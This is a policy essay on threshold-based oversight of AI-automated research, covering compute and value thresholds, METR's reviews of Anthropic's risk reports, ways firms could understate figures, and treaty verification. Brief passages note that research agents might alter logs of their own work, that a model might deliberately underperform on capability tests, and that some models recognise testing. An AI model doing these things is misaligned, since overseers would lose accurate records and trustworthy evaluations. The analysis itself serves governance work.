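Ball also thinks a ban would do harm. Every leading company's safety plans rely on AI to monitor agents, strengthen security and help with alignment research, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. In biology, the abilities that could help someone design a dangerous virus could also lead to new treatments. Ball accepts that faster progress would raise the risks but thinks a ban would give up too many of the benefits.

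The objection is strong against a general prohibition, such as Representative Khanna's planned ban on AI that improves itself, if the final text defines self-improvement broadly. An exemption for safety research would be of limited help. Ball points out that alignment research can also make models more capable, and Davidson doubts that anyone can separate the two cleanly. Davidson nevertheless suggests, with little confidence, that companies should spend more than twice as much of their internal inference compute on alignment as on improving capabilities, or over two-thirds of the total. Anthropic estimates that safety work received about 12% of the computing for AI-driven research in one week in July. A rule requiring such a large change would give companies a strong incentive to relabel ordinary research as safety work.

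A company that crosses a threshold could be required to report how it uses AI, admit inspectors and undergo an audit while its agents continue all their research, including work on safety and medicine. Ball supports embedded outside evaluators, disclosure of worrying incidents and audits for the largest companies. He and supporters of a threshold could therefore agree on much of what should happen first, even if they disagree about how dangerous the acceleration is.

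Chan, Winter and colleagues would still disagree with the Institute for Progress about what to do if inspectors found something alarming, such as a successor model whose training no employee understood. Disclosure by itself gives a government no power to intervene. Chan, Winter and colleagues want options for a pause prepared in advance, whereas the Institute for Progress puts more weight on avoiding a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

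Ball distinguishes AI that assists researchers from AI that plans and builds its successor alone, and the second case could be a separate trigger for stronger powers. An acceleration factor does not show which case applies, but records of who chose the research goals and who approved the last large training run could help. A law could require reporting once internal AI research passed a low threshold, and allow a regulator to halt a training run only when those records showed that no person had made the decision.

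## Reporting the figure, checking it, and ways it can be distorted

Any law that depends on how much research AI does, or on who approved a training run, needs records that only the company holds. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper from October, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that no company in the industry, from frontier laboratories to the leading hardware vendors, reports systematically on automation. No company regularly discloses what share of its research AI does, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of its models' improvement comes from AI's ideas. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some numbers, but each chooses what to measure and when to publish.

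### From the company's logs to a figure

Suppose a law required the invented laboratory to file the replacement cost of its AI's research every quarter. The laboratory has its payroll, project records and chip usage logs. If it rents chips, the cloud provider can confirm the total hours, but not whether a job served customers or tested an idea for the next model. Staff must decide which jobs were research, estimate how long people would have taken, and choose an hourly wage. These judgements will usually affect the result far more than errors in the logs.

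AI already makes some of the judgments behind such figures. Anthropic's models rated the work for its automation index, and an AI classifier at OpenAI estimated how long tasks would have taken people. Sarma and colleagues warn that research agents have insider-level access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. Such an agent might also be able to alter the records of its own work, so a regulator would want copies of the logs stored where agents can't change them.

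### Two outside reviews of Anthropic

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed that argument in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support it.

METR thought a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. In its summary, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, which matters because each answer in a survey of 20 people accounts for five percentage points.

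METR also objected to the logic of Anthropic's focus on full automation, because AI could speed up AI research substantially before then, which could contribute to the same danger.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed if Anthropic's report had been its only evidence, but by May it also had its own test results, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in a key field. The lack of such reports is useful evidence only for a released model. An unreleased model has no outside users to report anything, so a reviewer has to rely much more on the company's own evidence.

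METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and wrote a second version of its review to cover the changes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that the report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on. The report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. A company can therefore withhold a great deal of evidence without redacting anything from its report. METR learned more than ordinary readers could because Anthropic gave it a draft internal review and answered more than two dozen questions.

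For the November study, METR saw much more and wrote a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had used this right and whether its own findings depended on the removed material.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he argued that publishing the exact causes of the speedup would be commercially harmful and would show others how to go faster, making the risks worse. This concern is reasonable if the causes are techniques that competitors could copy, but outsiders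 can't tell how much of the redacted material describes such techniques.

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. According to the German text of the report at uncutnews.ch, much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Readers can't judge that evidence for themselves or compare it with evidence from elsewhere. This matters more than it would for a simple measurement, because another team with the same data might have arrived at a different number.

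The missing material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as thezvi points out, so readers can't check why METR saw no serious ones ahead.

Outside assessments don't always lose this much. METR could say of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The study examined whether AI agents inside the companies might start operating without authorisation. A company probably reveals less by discussing how it controls its agents than by explaining why its research has become faster.

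METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

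The public sentence agreed with Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not false. But it left out the uncertainty that mattered most, given that the company's own threshold was 2. A law could prevent this by requiring companies to publish a range whenever an estimate is close to a threshold.

METR's access had limits too. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. Two Anthropic researchers collected much of the data and helped analyse it. They were probably the best people for the job, but a reviewer working from records the company has selected can find errors more easily than omissions. Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it did not test them itself.

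Written assurances from the company can help guard against omissions. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, METR asked the company to confirm a checklist of assumptions that METR expected the report's argument to depend on. Financial auditors similarly ask managers to sign a letter confirming that they have handed over all the relevant records. Such a letter makes an omission much harder to excuse later, though it doesn't prove that the records are complete.

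### Four ways to move the figure

A laboratory could stay below a threshold without falsifying records, most simply by classifying research as product work. Suppose AI agents make a model cheaper to run. This helps customers but also lets the laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. If the laboratory classified a third of its agents' research as product work, its reported replacement cost would fall from $1bn to about $0.67bn.

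A company can also choose what price to put on its own AI, and which price favours it depends on how the law defines the figure. The invented laboratory's AI costs $0.2bn a year at the price outside customers pay. Suppose running it costs 40% of that, or $0.08bn. The laboratory would prefer the lower price if the threshold applies to spending on AI, and the higher price if it applies to value added. Subtracting the higher price from the $1bn replacement cost leaves $0.8bn of value added, while subtracting the lower one leaves $0.92bn, so a threshold of $0.9bn would cover the laboratory only if it used the lower price.

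The laboratory could also split the work between affiliates. Two affiliates that each reported $0.5bn of automated research would both be below a $1bn threshold. Applying the threshold to the whole group's total prevents this, and any prices the affiliates charge each other cancel out. The total would still leave out work done by an outside contractor that runs the laboratory's agents, or by a start-up in which the laboratory owns a minority stake.

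Finally, the laboratory could choose a favourable baseline. AI doubles its researchers' output compared with having no AI. If last year's tools already raised output by 60%, the uplift compared with last year is only 1.25. With b at 0.1, the AI contribution it reports falls from $0.7bn to $0.2bn. If the laboratory updated the baseline every year and achieved the same gain each time, its researchers would be three times as productive after five years, but on the same budget it would never report more than $0.2bn in any year.

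### Lessons from tax

Tax authorities have dealt with similar problems for decades. Many countries give companies tax relief for research, so the authorities have to decide what counts as research. They also police transfer pricing, the prices that companies in the same group charge each other, because a group can use these prices to move profits to low-tax countries. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the standard reference for each problem.

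| Figure | Who calculates it | Who checks it | Can the checker demand records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February risk assessment | Anthropic | METR | No |
| Acceleration at Anthropic, November | METR, with help from Anthropic's staff | Anthropic's staff gave feedback | No |
| Research tax relief | The company | The tax authority, for selected claims | Yes |
| Transfer prices | The corporate group | Tax authorities in the countries involved | Yes |

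The OECD's *Frascati Manual* (2015) defines research and development (R&D) for official statistics, and many tax rules use similar definitions. To qualify as R&D, an activity must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. Software development qualifies only if the project depends on a scientific or technological advance and aims to resolve a scientific or technological uncertainty. Routine debugging and maintenance of existing systems don't count.

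This definition would exclude much of what AI agents do at a laboratory. Claude's 800 fixes for one class of errors would probably count as maintenance, though the same kind of fix within an experimental project could count as research. The exclusion is sensible for a tax relief meant to reward new knowledge, but an oversight law also needs to cover routine work that makes the next model arrive sooner. Legislators could therefore borrow the manual's method of classifying whole projects, but would need a broader test for which projects count.

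Companies have an incentive to classify more of their work as research when they claim tax relief and less when they want to avoid oversight. A regulator with access to both filings could ask why a company called a project research in its tax return and product development in its oversight report. Some discrepancies would be legitimate because the two definitions would differ, but the company would have to explain them.

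The OECD's *Transfer Pricing Guidelines* (2022) require affiliates to charge each other what independent companies would have charged in similar circumstances. The most direct method is to find the price of a comparable sale between unrelated parties. For a released AI model, the price outside customers pay is an obvious starting point, adjusted for discounts to large buyers. But most of the research may be done by an unreleased model, which has no outside price.

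Under the guidelines, the treatment of a group's valuable knowledge depends not only on who legally owns it but also on which affiliates developed, enhanced, maintained, protected and exploited it, and which ones controlled the risks. The same approach would help with contractors, because the regulator could attribute automated research to the company that directs the agents and receives the results, regardless of who owns the chips.

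Large groups also prepare a master file describing the whole business, a local file covering particular transactions, and a country-by-country report listing revenue, profit, tax and employees in each country. Under the guidelines, tax authorities may use the country-by-country report to look for risks, but not as conclusive evidence that prices are wrong. An AI regulator could similarly treat a filed dollar figure as a reason to examine the detailed records before imposing expensive duties.

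When an affiliate sells knowledge whose value is very uncertain, the guidelines also let the tax authority use the knowledge's later earnings as evidence of whether the original price was reasonable. The authority generally accepts the price if replacing forecast earnings with actual earnings would have changed it by no more than 20%. A regulator could test forecasts of acceleration in the same way. If a laboratory predicted a factor of 1.6 and reached 2.2 six months later, it would have to show what it could not have known when it made the forecast.

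A company and a tax authority can also agree on a pricing method in advance, usually for several years. This would be especially useful for automated research, because neither side would know yet which baseline or price favoured the company. The agreement would need to end early if the company's use of AI changed greatly.

These tax systems are slow, which is a serious weakness in a model for AI oversight. Groups have a year after the end of the financial year to file the country-by-country report, and disputes can last much longer. Tax authorities can tolerate the delay because they can collect unpaid tax later, with interest. If an AI regulator learned two years late that a laboratory had passed a threshold, it could fine the company, but it would have lost two years in which it could have acted.

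### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

A company seeking investors has reason to exaggerate how much of its research is automated, because automation suggests lower wage bills and faster progress. The same company has reason to understate the figure to a regulator if a high one brings audits or limits. A company can also use alarming numbers to support a political argument. While METR was still doing its assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and evidence of rapid acceleration strengthens his case. This doesn't make METR's finding wrong, but a regulator can't assume every error will make the figure too low.

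People also exaggerate without any financial motive. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers and found their answers broadly consistent with one another. It removed only 3% of respondents for anomalies, but still doubted that the gains were as large as people reported. An audit that only looked for contradictions would have accepted most of these answers.

In the United States, accounting rules and tax rules define income differently, so a large corporation files a schedule with its tax return that reconciles the profit it reported to shareholders with its taxable income. An AI company could likewise reconcile any statement about automation in a prospectus with its filing to the regulator. This would make it harder for the company to describe the same agents to investors as a research workforce and to the government as a customer-service tool.

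### Remedies, and which ones exist

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company over a long period. In September, Amodei proposed them for the leading laboratories and named METR as suitable. Anthropic has since made them part of its commitment to slow the frontier. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he also supported independent evaluators with employee-like access. McCandlish describes the November study as separate from Anthropic's commitment.

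An embedded evaluator can see how staff classify a project when they start it, instead of reconstructing the decision months later. But under the November terms, the evaluator could still publish only what the company allowed. Both companies' promises are voluntary, so either could end the arrangement if it became inconvenient. A law could fix this by giving evaluators a right to records and requiring them to tell the regulator if the company withheld any.

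Filing the evidence confidentially with a regulator would address most of Anthropic's reasons for redaction, including its concern that publication would help competitors. thezvi wants Congress to see METR's full report and suggests a subpoena. Regular filing would be better than a single subpoena because it would show changes over time, but the regulator would hold secrets that competitors and foreign governments would like to steal.

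The agency would also need staff who can understand the data. METR's study took about two and a half full-time people 11 weeks, nearly a quarter of a year. At that rate, reviewing five companies every quarter would take about a dozen full-time staff. The number would be higher if companies cooperated less than Anthropic did, but the cost is small compared with what these companies spend.

California's SB 53 already contains part of such a system, though it doesn't require companies to report a figure for automated research. Large frontier developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and these summaries are exempt from public-records requests. Companies may redact trade secrets from the documents the law requires them to publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions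 as far as they can and keep the full text for five years.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report violations of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk. An engineer who noticed that managers had recorded research agents as product tools might not be a covered employee, and the false record might not be something the law protects employees for reporting. US securities law offers broader protection, and sometimes large rewards, to people who report that a company has misled investors. An employee of a listed company would therefore probably be safer reporting that the company had exaggerated automation to shareholders than reporting that it had understated automation to a safety regulator.

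The penalties are small. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.01% of the invented laboratory's annual budget, and delaying a training run by a day could easily cost more.

Tax law has a stronger remedy for missing records. If a business can't support its figures, the tax authority can generally make its own estimate, and the business has to prove that estimate wrong. An AI regulator with a similar power could treat a laboratory as above the threshold until it produced the logs. The laboratory would have a reason to keep good records from the start, including records of how its researchers worked before AI, which it can't recreate later.

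## Economic and compute thresholds compared on the same cases

A threshold on automated research would need far more record-keeping and auditing than a compute threshold. The effort is worthwhile only if it covers dangerous activity that simpler rules miss. Five invented cases can test this. In each, a company comes under oversight if it meets one of these conditions:

- it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations;
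- it has more than $500 million in yearly revenue;
- AI does research for it worth more than $1bn a year, measured by replacement cost;
- AI makes its research on AI at least 1.5 times as fast.

California uses the first two together, but here each condition stands alone.

| Case | Training compute | Revenue | Value of AI's research | AI-attributable acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large training run, model does no research | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
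| Existing model, many copies working on a laboratory's own research | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Depends on how much research labour matters |
| Small firm with a cheap distilled model | Not covered, unless the larger model's compute counts | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Drug company whose AI does research worth billions | Not covered | Covered | Covered, unless only research on AI counts | Not covered |
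| Low-compute model with dangerous biological ability | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

### Scale without research, and research without scale

The very large training run belongs to a start-up that spends about $350 million on a voice and translation model, using 5 × 10^26 operations. It sells the model to call centres for $200 million a year and uses no AI in its own research. Only the compute rule applies, and this may well be a false alarm. The start-up could contest the classification under the EU's AI Act, but it would have to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, as Maldonado explains in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. If it succeeded, Heim and Koessler note, it could stop further testing and drop any precautionary security measures.

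But the compute rule could also be right. The company does not use the model for research, but that does not show what the model can do. If the model were good at breaking into computers, the other three rules would not cover it, because the start-up happens to make its money from call centres.

False alarms will become more common if the threshold stays at 10^26. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

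The second case is the hypothetical laboratory after the price of its AI fell and it tripled its use of AI. AI now does work that would cost $3 billion a year in salaries. The laboratory earns only $40 million because it reserves its best models for internal use. It has not trained a large model for some time. It runs thousands of copies of a model that took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, and uses the rest of its compute for small experiments.

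Neither the compute threshold nor the revenue threshold covers this laboratory, although rapid, unseen research of this kind is the main reason to consider an economic threshold. If its model had taken 2 × 10^26 operations to train, the compute rule would have covered it regardless of how many copies were running. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) similarly argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a system of dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel isn't obviously safer than one large model just because each part took less compute to train.

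The compute rule could miss the next model too. Suppose the laboratory's agents discover a design that needs only a fifth of the usual compute. A successor as capable as a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would then take 6 × 10^25 and stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the law should cover a model whose design came from another covered model, and what to do when people contributed much of the idea. Legislators could answer these questions, but their answers might well vary by state.

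The acceleration rule is less dependable here than the money rule because its result depends on b, which measures how much research labour matters. AI has made each researcher four times as productive. If b is 0.1, the laboratory's research is 1.15 times as fast as it would be without AI, which is below the threshold. If b is 0.3, it is 1.52 times as fast, just above the threshold. Replacement cost doesn't depend on b, so the money rule covers the laboratory either way.

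### Small firms, drug companies and dangerous biology

The small firm has twelve employees and $3 million in revenue. It spends a few thousand dollars training a coding model on the outputs of a much larger one, then uses that model to develop its next product. The firm spends $2 million a year on staff and $0.5 million on computing, and AI doubles what the staff get done. The research AI does is worth $2 million at replacement cost.

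The acceleration rule nonetheless covers the firm. Labour makes up 80% of its spending, so b is about 0.8 and doubling the labour makes research 1.74 times as fast. The same doubling would speed up the invented laboratory's research by only 7%, because most of its money goes on chips. Without a minimum size, an acceleration threshold would therefore place a greater burden on small firms that rely on people than on rich laboratories that rely on computing.

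Whether the compute rule covers the firm depends on whether the law counts the compute used to train the larger model, known as the teacher. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) supports counting it, because narrow counting rules let developers leave out much of their work. But if training the teacher took 3 × 10^26 operations, counting them would give the firm the same duties as a frontier developer for a training run that cost about as much as a laptop. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but Maldonado reports that the state replaced this provision with California's wording in March 2026. None of the four rules would reveal whether the small model had inherited a dangerous ability from its teacher.

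The drug company has $40bn in revenue, and its AI does $3bn worth of research on new medicines. Its specialised biological models need about 100 times less compute than general ones, according to an estimate that Heim and Koessler cite. Its automated research is worth as much as the laboratory's, but none of it helps develop the next AI model. Under an economic threshold that counted all research, inspectors with expertise in AI training would therefore go to a company that trains no frontier models.

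The law therefore has to say which research counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a spending threshold. It counts only work on advanced models that are trained on broad data and that the developer intends, or could foresee, will handle many kinds of intellectual task. A developer is covered if it spent more than $1bn on such work in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. Legislators could adapt this wording by replacing spending with the value of AI's contribution, which would keep the $1bn threshold and exclude the drug company.

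This definition also has problems. If AI agents designed a much faster chip, AI progress would speed up, but the work might not count because nobody was training a model. If the drug company trained a general scientific assistant for its chemists, that project probably would count, even though its purpose was still to find medicines.

In the last case, a university group trains a model on genetic and protein sequences with 5 × 10^23 operations. At the prices Heim and Koessler assume, this costs about $350,000. The model could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, but none of the four rules covers it. The group has no revenue, and AI does little research for the group and does not speed up AI progress.

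President Biden's order would have covered this model through its separate threshold of 10^23 for biological data. But Heim and Koessler were unsure whether such a threshold made sense, because data quality matters much more for specialised biological tools, researchers know less about how these tools' abilities grow with compute, and a great many groups could afford to train one. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating large companies would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer, though they favour investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

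Simple systems can also cause harm. *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (van der Geest, 2025) describes a simple risk-profiling algorithm that the Dutch tax agency used to look for benefits fraud. It wrongly flagged many low-income and minority families, and the consequences included debt, family separations and suicides. Rules about how organisations use AI are much better suited to this kind of harm than any of the four thresholds.

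### Timing and precision

Suppose a company books chips in January for a training run from April to June. Its staff and agents start using the model in July, and in October the company reports on its automated research for the quarter. A compute rule could apply from January, but a value rule could apply only from October, after agents had spent three months working on the next model.

This early notice also makes developers less likely to cross a threshold by accident. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* points out that developers could cross a capability threshold by mistake, since they learn what a model can do only after training it. They could cross a value threshold by mistake for the same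 reason.

A law could require notification earlier by counting the computing a company has budgeted for its agents, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording counts planned spending. The budget would not measure how much research the agents would do, but it could justify an early notification. Compute thresholds lose their advantage in the case of the invented laboratory, which has no large training run to announce.

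Compute is also easier to measure, though less exact than it looks. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer who restarts training from an earlier point should count both the failed stretch and its repeat, and how to count compute for a model that keeps learning after release. They cite estimates from 2025 that training after the main run took 10% to 20% of a model's total compute. If the main run used 9 × 10^25 operations, the total would be between 1.0 and 1.1 × 10^26, so counting the later training could put the model above the threshold.

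An error of this size matters little, because when training compute was growing fourfold a year, a 25% error shifted the date a developer crossed a threshold by about two months. The value of automated research is far less certain. Estimates for the invented laboratory at an uplift of 2 ranged from $0.2bn to $2.3bn, depending on what the law measured and how much research labour mattered.

Effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms, falls between the two. By this measure, the laboratory's efficient successor model would count as 3 × 10^26 operations instead of 6 × 10^25. This would fix one weakness of the compute rule, but it still wouldn't count the agents. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use it yet. Researchers disagree on which measure of performance to use, outsiders would struggle to check the result, and publishing the figure could tell competitors how much a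 company's algorithms had improved.

### What each rule costs and discourages

Counting training compute costs an honest company very little, because it needs the number anyway. Valuing automated research requires staff to sort projects, estimate hours and answer auditors' questions throughout the year. METR's study of Anthropic took about half a person-year. At $300,000 per person-year, one such review would cost around $160,000, which is trivial for the invented laboratory but about 5% of the small firm's revenue. For a large company, giving outsiders access to its research plans is a greater burden than the expense.

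A value threshold also burdens useful work. Suppose a laboratory's automated research is worth $990 million, and its agents could take on another project worth $20 million. If crossing the $1 billion threshold meant spending $5 million on auditing, the project would still be worth doing. If it meant pausing research, the laboratory would probably drop the project or have people do it instead, which would take longer. The project would count towards the threshold even if it were a better way to detect misbehaving agents.

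A compute threshold instead puts the burden on large training runs. Van der Geest warns that developers may design models to stay just below it. Developers already have strong reasons to save on chips, so the threshold probably has little extra effect on their designs.

Revenue thresholds can discourage sales. A company with $490 million in revenue might delay a new product and use the model internally, where the public would know less about it. This is probably rare, since few companies would give up much income to avoid an audit.

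Thresholds on speed or danger create a different problem, because a company can avoid learning that it has crossed one by not measuring. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect developers to investigate dangerous abilities less if finding one brings them under regulation. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, similarly warn that thresholds based on estimated risk give companies an incentive to produce low estimates. An acceleration threshold would give companies a reason not to keep a good baseline for measuring how much their research has sped up. The law would have to require that measurement even from companies that didn't expect to be near the threshold.

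### What countries could check in each other's laboratories

These differences matter more between countries that don't trust each other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out MIRI's draft treaty, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI calculates that they would take 730 days to perform 10^24 operations.

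The draft limits compute because inspectors can find and count chips. Training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and only a few companies make them. One country can therefore check on another without relying on its accounts. MIRI chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, and because algorithms will probably have improved by the time governments sign an agreement.

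Better algorithms would still weaken the limit over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could in five years match a model trained today with 10^24 operations by using about 4 × 10^21, too few to require approval. A single discovery can also equal years of ordinary progress. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

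The draft therefore also bans research that advances frontier AI and research that would make the treaty harder to verify, such as methods for training a model across scattered chips. Inspectors would check that approved training runs used only known methods, because a new method would be evidence of banned research.

If negotiators instead allowed each country $1bn of automated AI research a year, they would first have to agree on the wages used to value it. Work equal to 10,000 researcher-years is worth $3bn at $300,000 a year but only $0.75bn at $75,000, so the country with lower pay could do four times as much research under the same limit. A common hourly rate would solve this, but the treaty would then in effect limit the hours of research rather than its value.

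Inspectors would also have to add up all the automated research in a country to show that it had exceeded a $1bn limit. Finding $10 million of it would not be enough, whereas a single prohibited experiment is enough to prove a violation of a ban.

The cost of research also doesn't show how much it threatens a treaty. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of these innovations needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. A research group could make such a discovery using a tiny part of its country's allowance. Some important methods show their full benefit only in large training runs, which inspectors could watch. That is a reason to review the training runs rather than put a price on the research.

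Scher lists 28 ways to verify restrictions on AI research, and a value limit would need several of the more intrusive ones instead of a chip count. Inspectors could work full-time inside laboratories, as they have at US nuclear power plants since 1978. Software could review code and experiment logs and show inspectors only the suspicious parts, or read what AI agents write to detect research as it happens. Laboratories could keep a tamper-proof record of their code. None of Scher's methods converts this evidence into hours and dollars, so someone would still have to do that.

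Monitoring AI agents would work only if it covered nearly every group of chips, because agents need so few chips. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. At present, inspectors could also watch the people with the necessary skills, perhaps tens of thousands of them. But once AI can do the research alone, a secret project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model.

An acceleration limit would be somewhat easier to check from outside. Inspectors could test each country's models regularly and investigate any unexplained improvement. But they could test only the models they knew about, and some models now recognise when someone is testing them, so Scher treats test results as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

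MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using models from before the treaty, including models trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues accept that once AI can largely automate AI research, governments must control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be more intrusive than controlling training alone. They wanted a treaty before AI reached that point. Agents already do a substantial part of the research at OpenAI and Anthropic, so a treaty signed now would probably need the more intrusive controls from the start.

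*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a treaty pause between a leading country and one six months behind. In the model, the pause holds as long as each side gains at least as much from cooperating as it loses from the monitoring needed to deter cheating. Both countries keep adding chips, so a cheater could catch up in 12 months at the start of the pause but in less than six months after two years. Deterring cheating therefore takes more and more monitoring.

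In Gan's example, the pause can hold for 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, it could hold for 31.8 months; if monitoring cost twice as much, it could not hold even at the start. These figures are illustrative and leave out the security risk of letting a rival's inspectors in. But if checking the value of research cost twice as much as checking chips, a treaty that was workable with a compute limit might be impossible with a value limit.

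### Using the measures in sequence

Within one country, a regulator can use several measures for different purposes. Compute can serve as a first filter, and capability tests can guide the choice of safeguards. Koessler and colleagues add estimates of risk, which would help decide where to set the capability thresholds. Measures of automated research could fit between the compute filter and the capability tests, as a reason to inspect a company more closely.

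For example, a law could apply basic reporting duties to any company that had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations or spent more than $1bn in a year on frontier AI research. This would cover both the call-centre start-up and the invented laboratory. The start-up would report that it used no AI in its research, and the regulator would ask little more of it. The laboratory would report thousands of agents at work, and the regulator would send inspectors. The security and human review it needed would then depend on tests of its models and records of what its agents could do without approval.

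An oversight law needs to apply when a company meets any one of its conditions. The FRONTIER Act requires a company to meet all of them, so the hypothetical laboratory would avoid the heavier duties despite its $10bn budget. Requiring only one would cover more harmless companies, which is acceptable as long as the first duties cost companies little.

The drug company and the small firm would stay outside this system, which seems right unless tests showed that one of their models was dangerous. The university's biological model would also stay outside, so it would need a separate rule covering dangerous biological abilities regardless of the developer's size. Someone would also have to test models that nobody had flagged.

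When measures are used in sequence, a dangerous company can slip through at each stage. If the first filter caught 95% of the companies that mattered, the research measure 80% and the capability tests 90%, and their errors were unrelated, the whole system would catch only 68%. The regulator should therefore be able to inspect a company or order tests without waiting for a research figure. Capability tests are also easy to get wrong. Heim and Koessler note that small changes in the instructions can greatly alter a model's results, that it is difficult to prove a model lacks an ability, and that a company or the model itself might deliberately produce a poor result.

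### The case for keeping compute alone

The simplest alternative is to keep compute as the only threshold and require every covered company to report its automated research. Any company with enough agents to transform its research has probably also trained a very large model. If so, a second threshold would cover almost no additional companies. The regulator could get the same information without defending a dollar figure in court, and companies would know in advance whether the law applied to them.

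Legislators could also fix the compute threshold instead of replacing it. Transformer suggests covering models that are as capable as those above the threshold, even if they took less compute. Heim and Koessler describe a threshold that moves automatically, for instance by staying at a tenth of the compute used for the largest model. If that model took 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26. A moving threshold would keep the rule from covering hundreds of ordinary models by 2030, but it would exempt older models that were still dangerous. Maldonado would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop and regularly update a definition based on dangerous abilities.

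This case is strong for deciding which companies must report. The invented laboratory is an exception, but a spending condition would cover it, and an accountant could check that condition more easily than the value of the laboratory's research. Compute alone works less well for deciding how much oversight each company needs. The call-centre start-up and a laboratory whose agents were designing its next model could both be above 10^26 operations and would then have the same duties. If those duties were only reports and occasional tests, the start-up could afford them. But the laboratory might need full-time inspectors, which would be excessive for the start-up, and a regulator could not distinguish the two companies by the number of operations in a training run.
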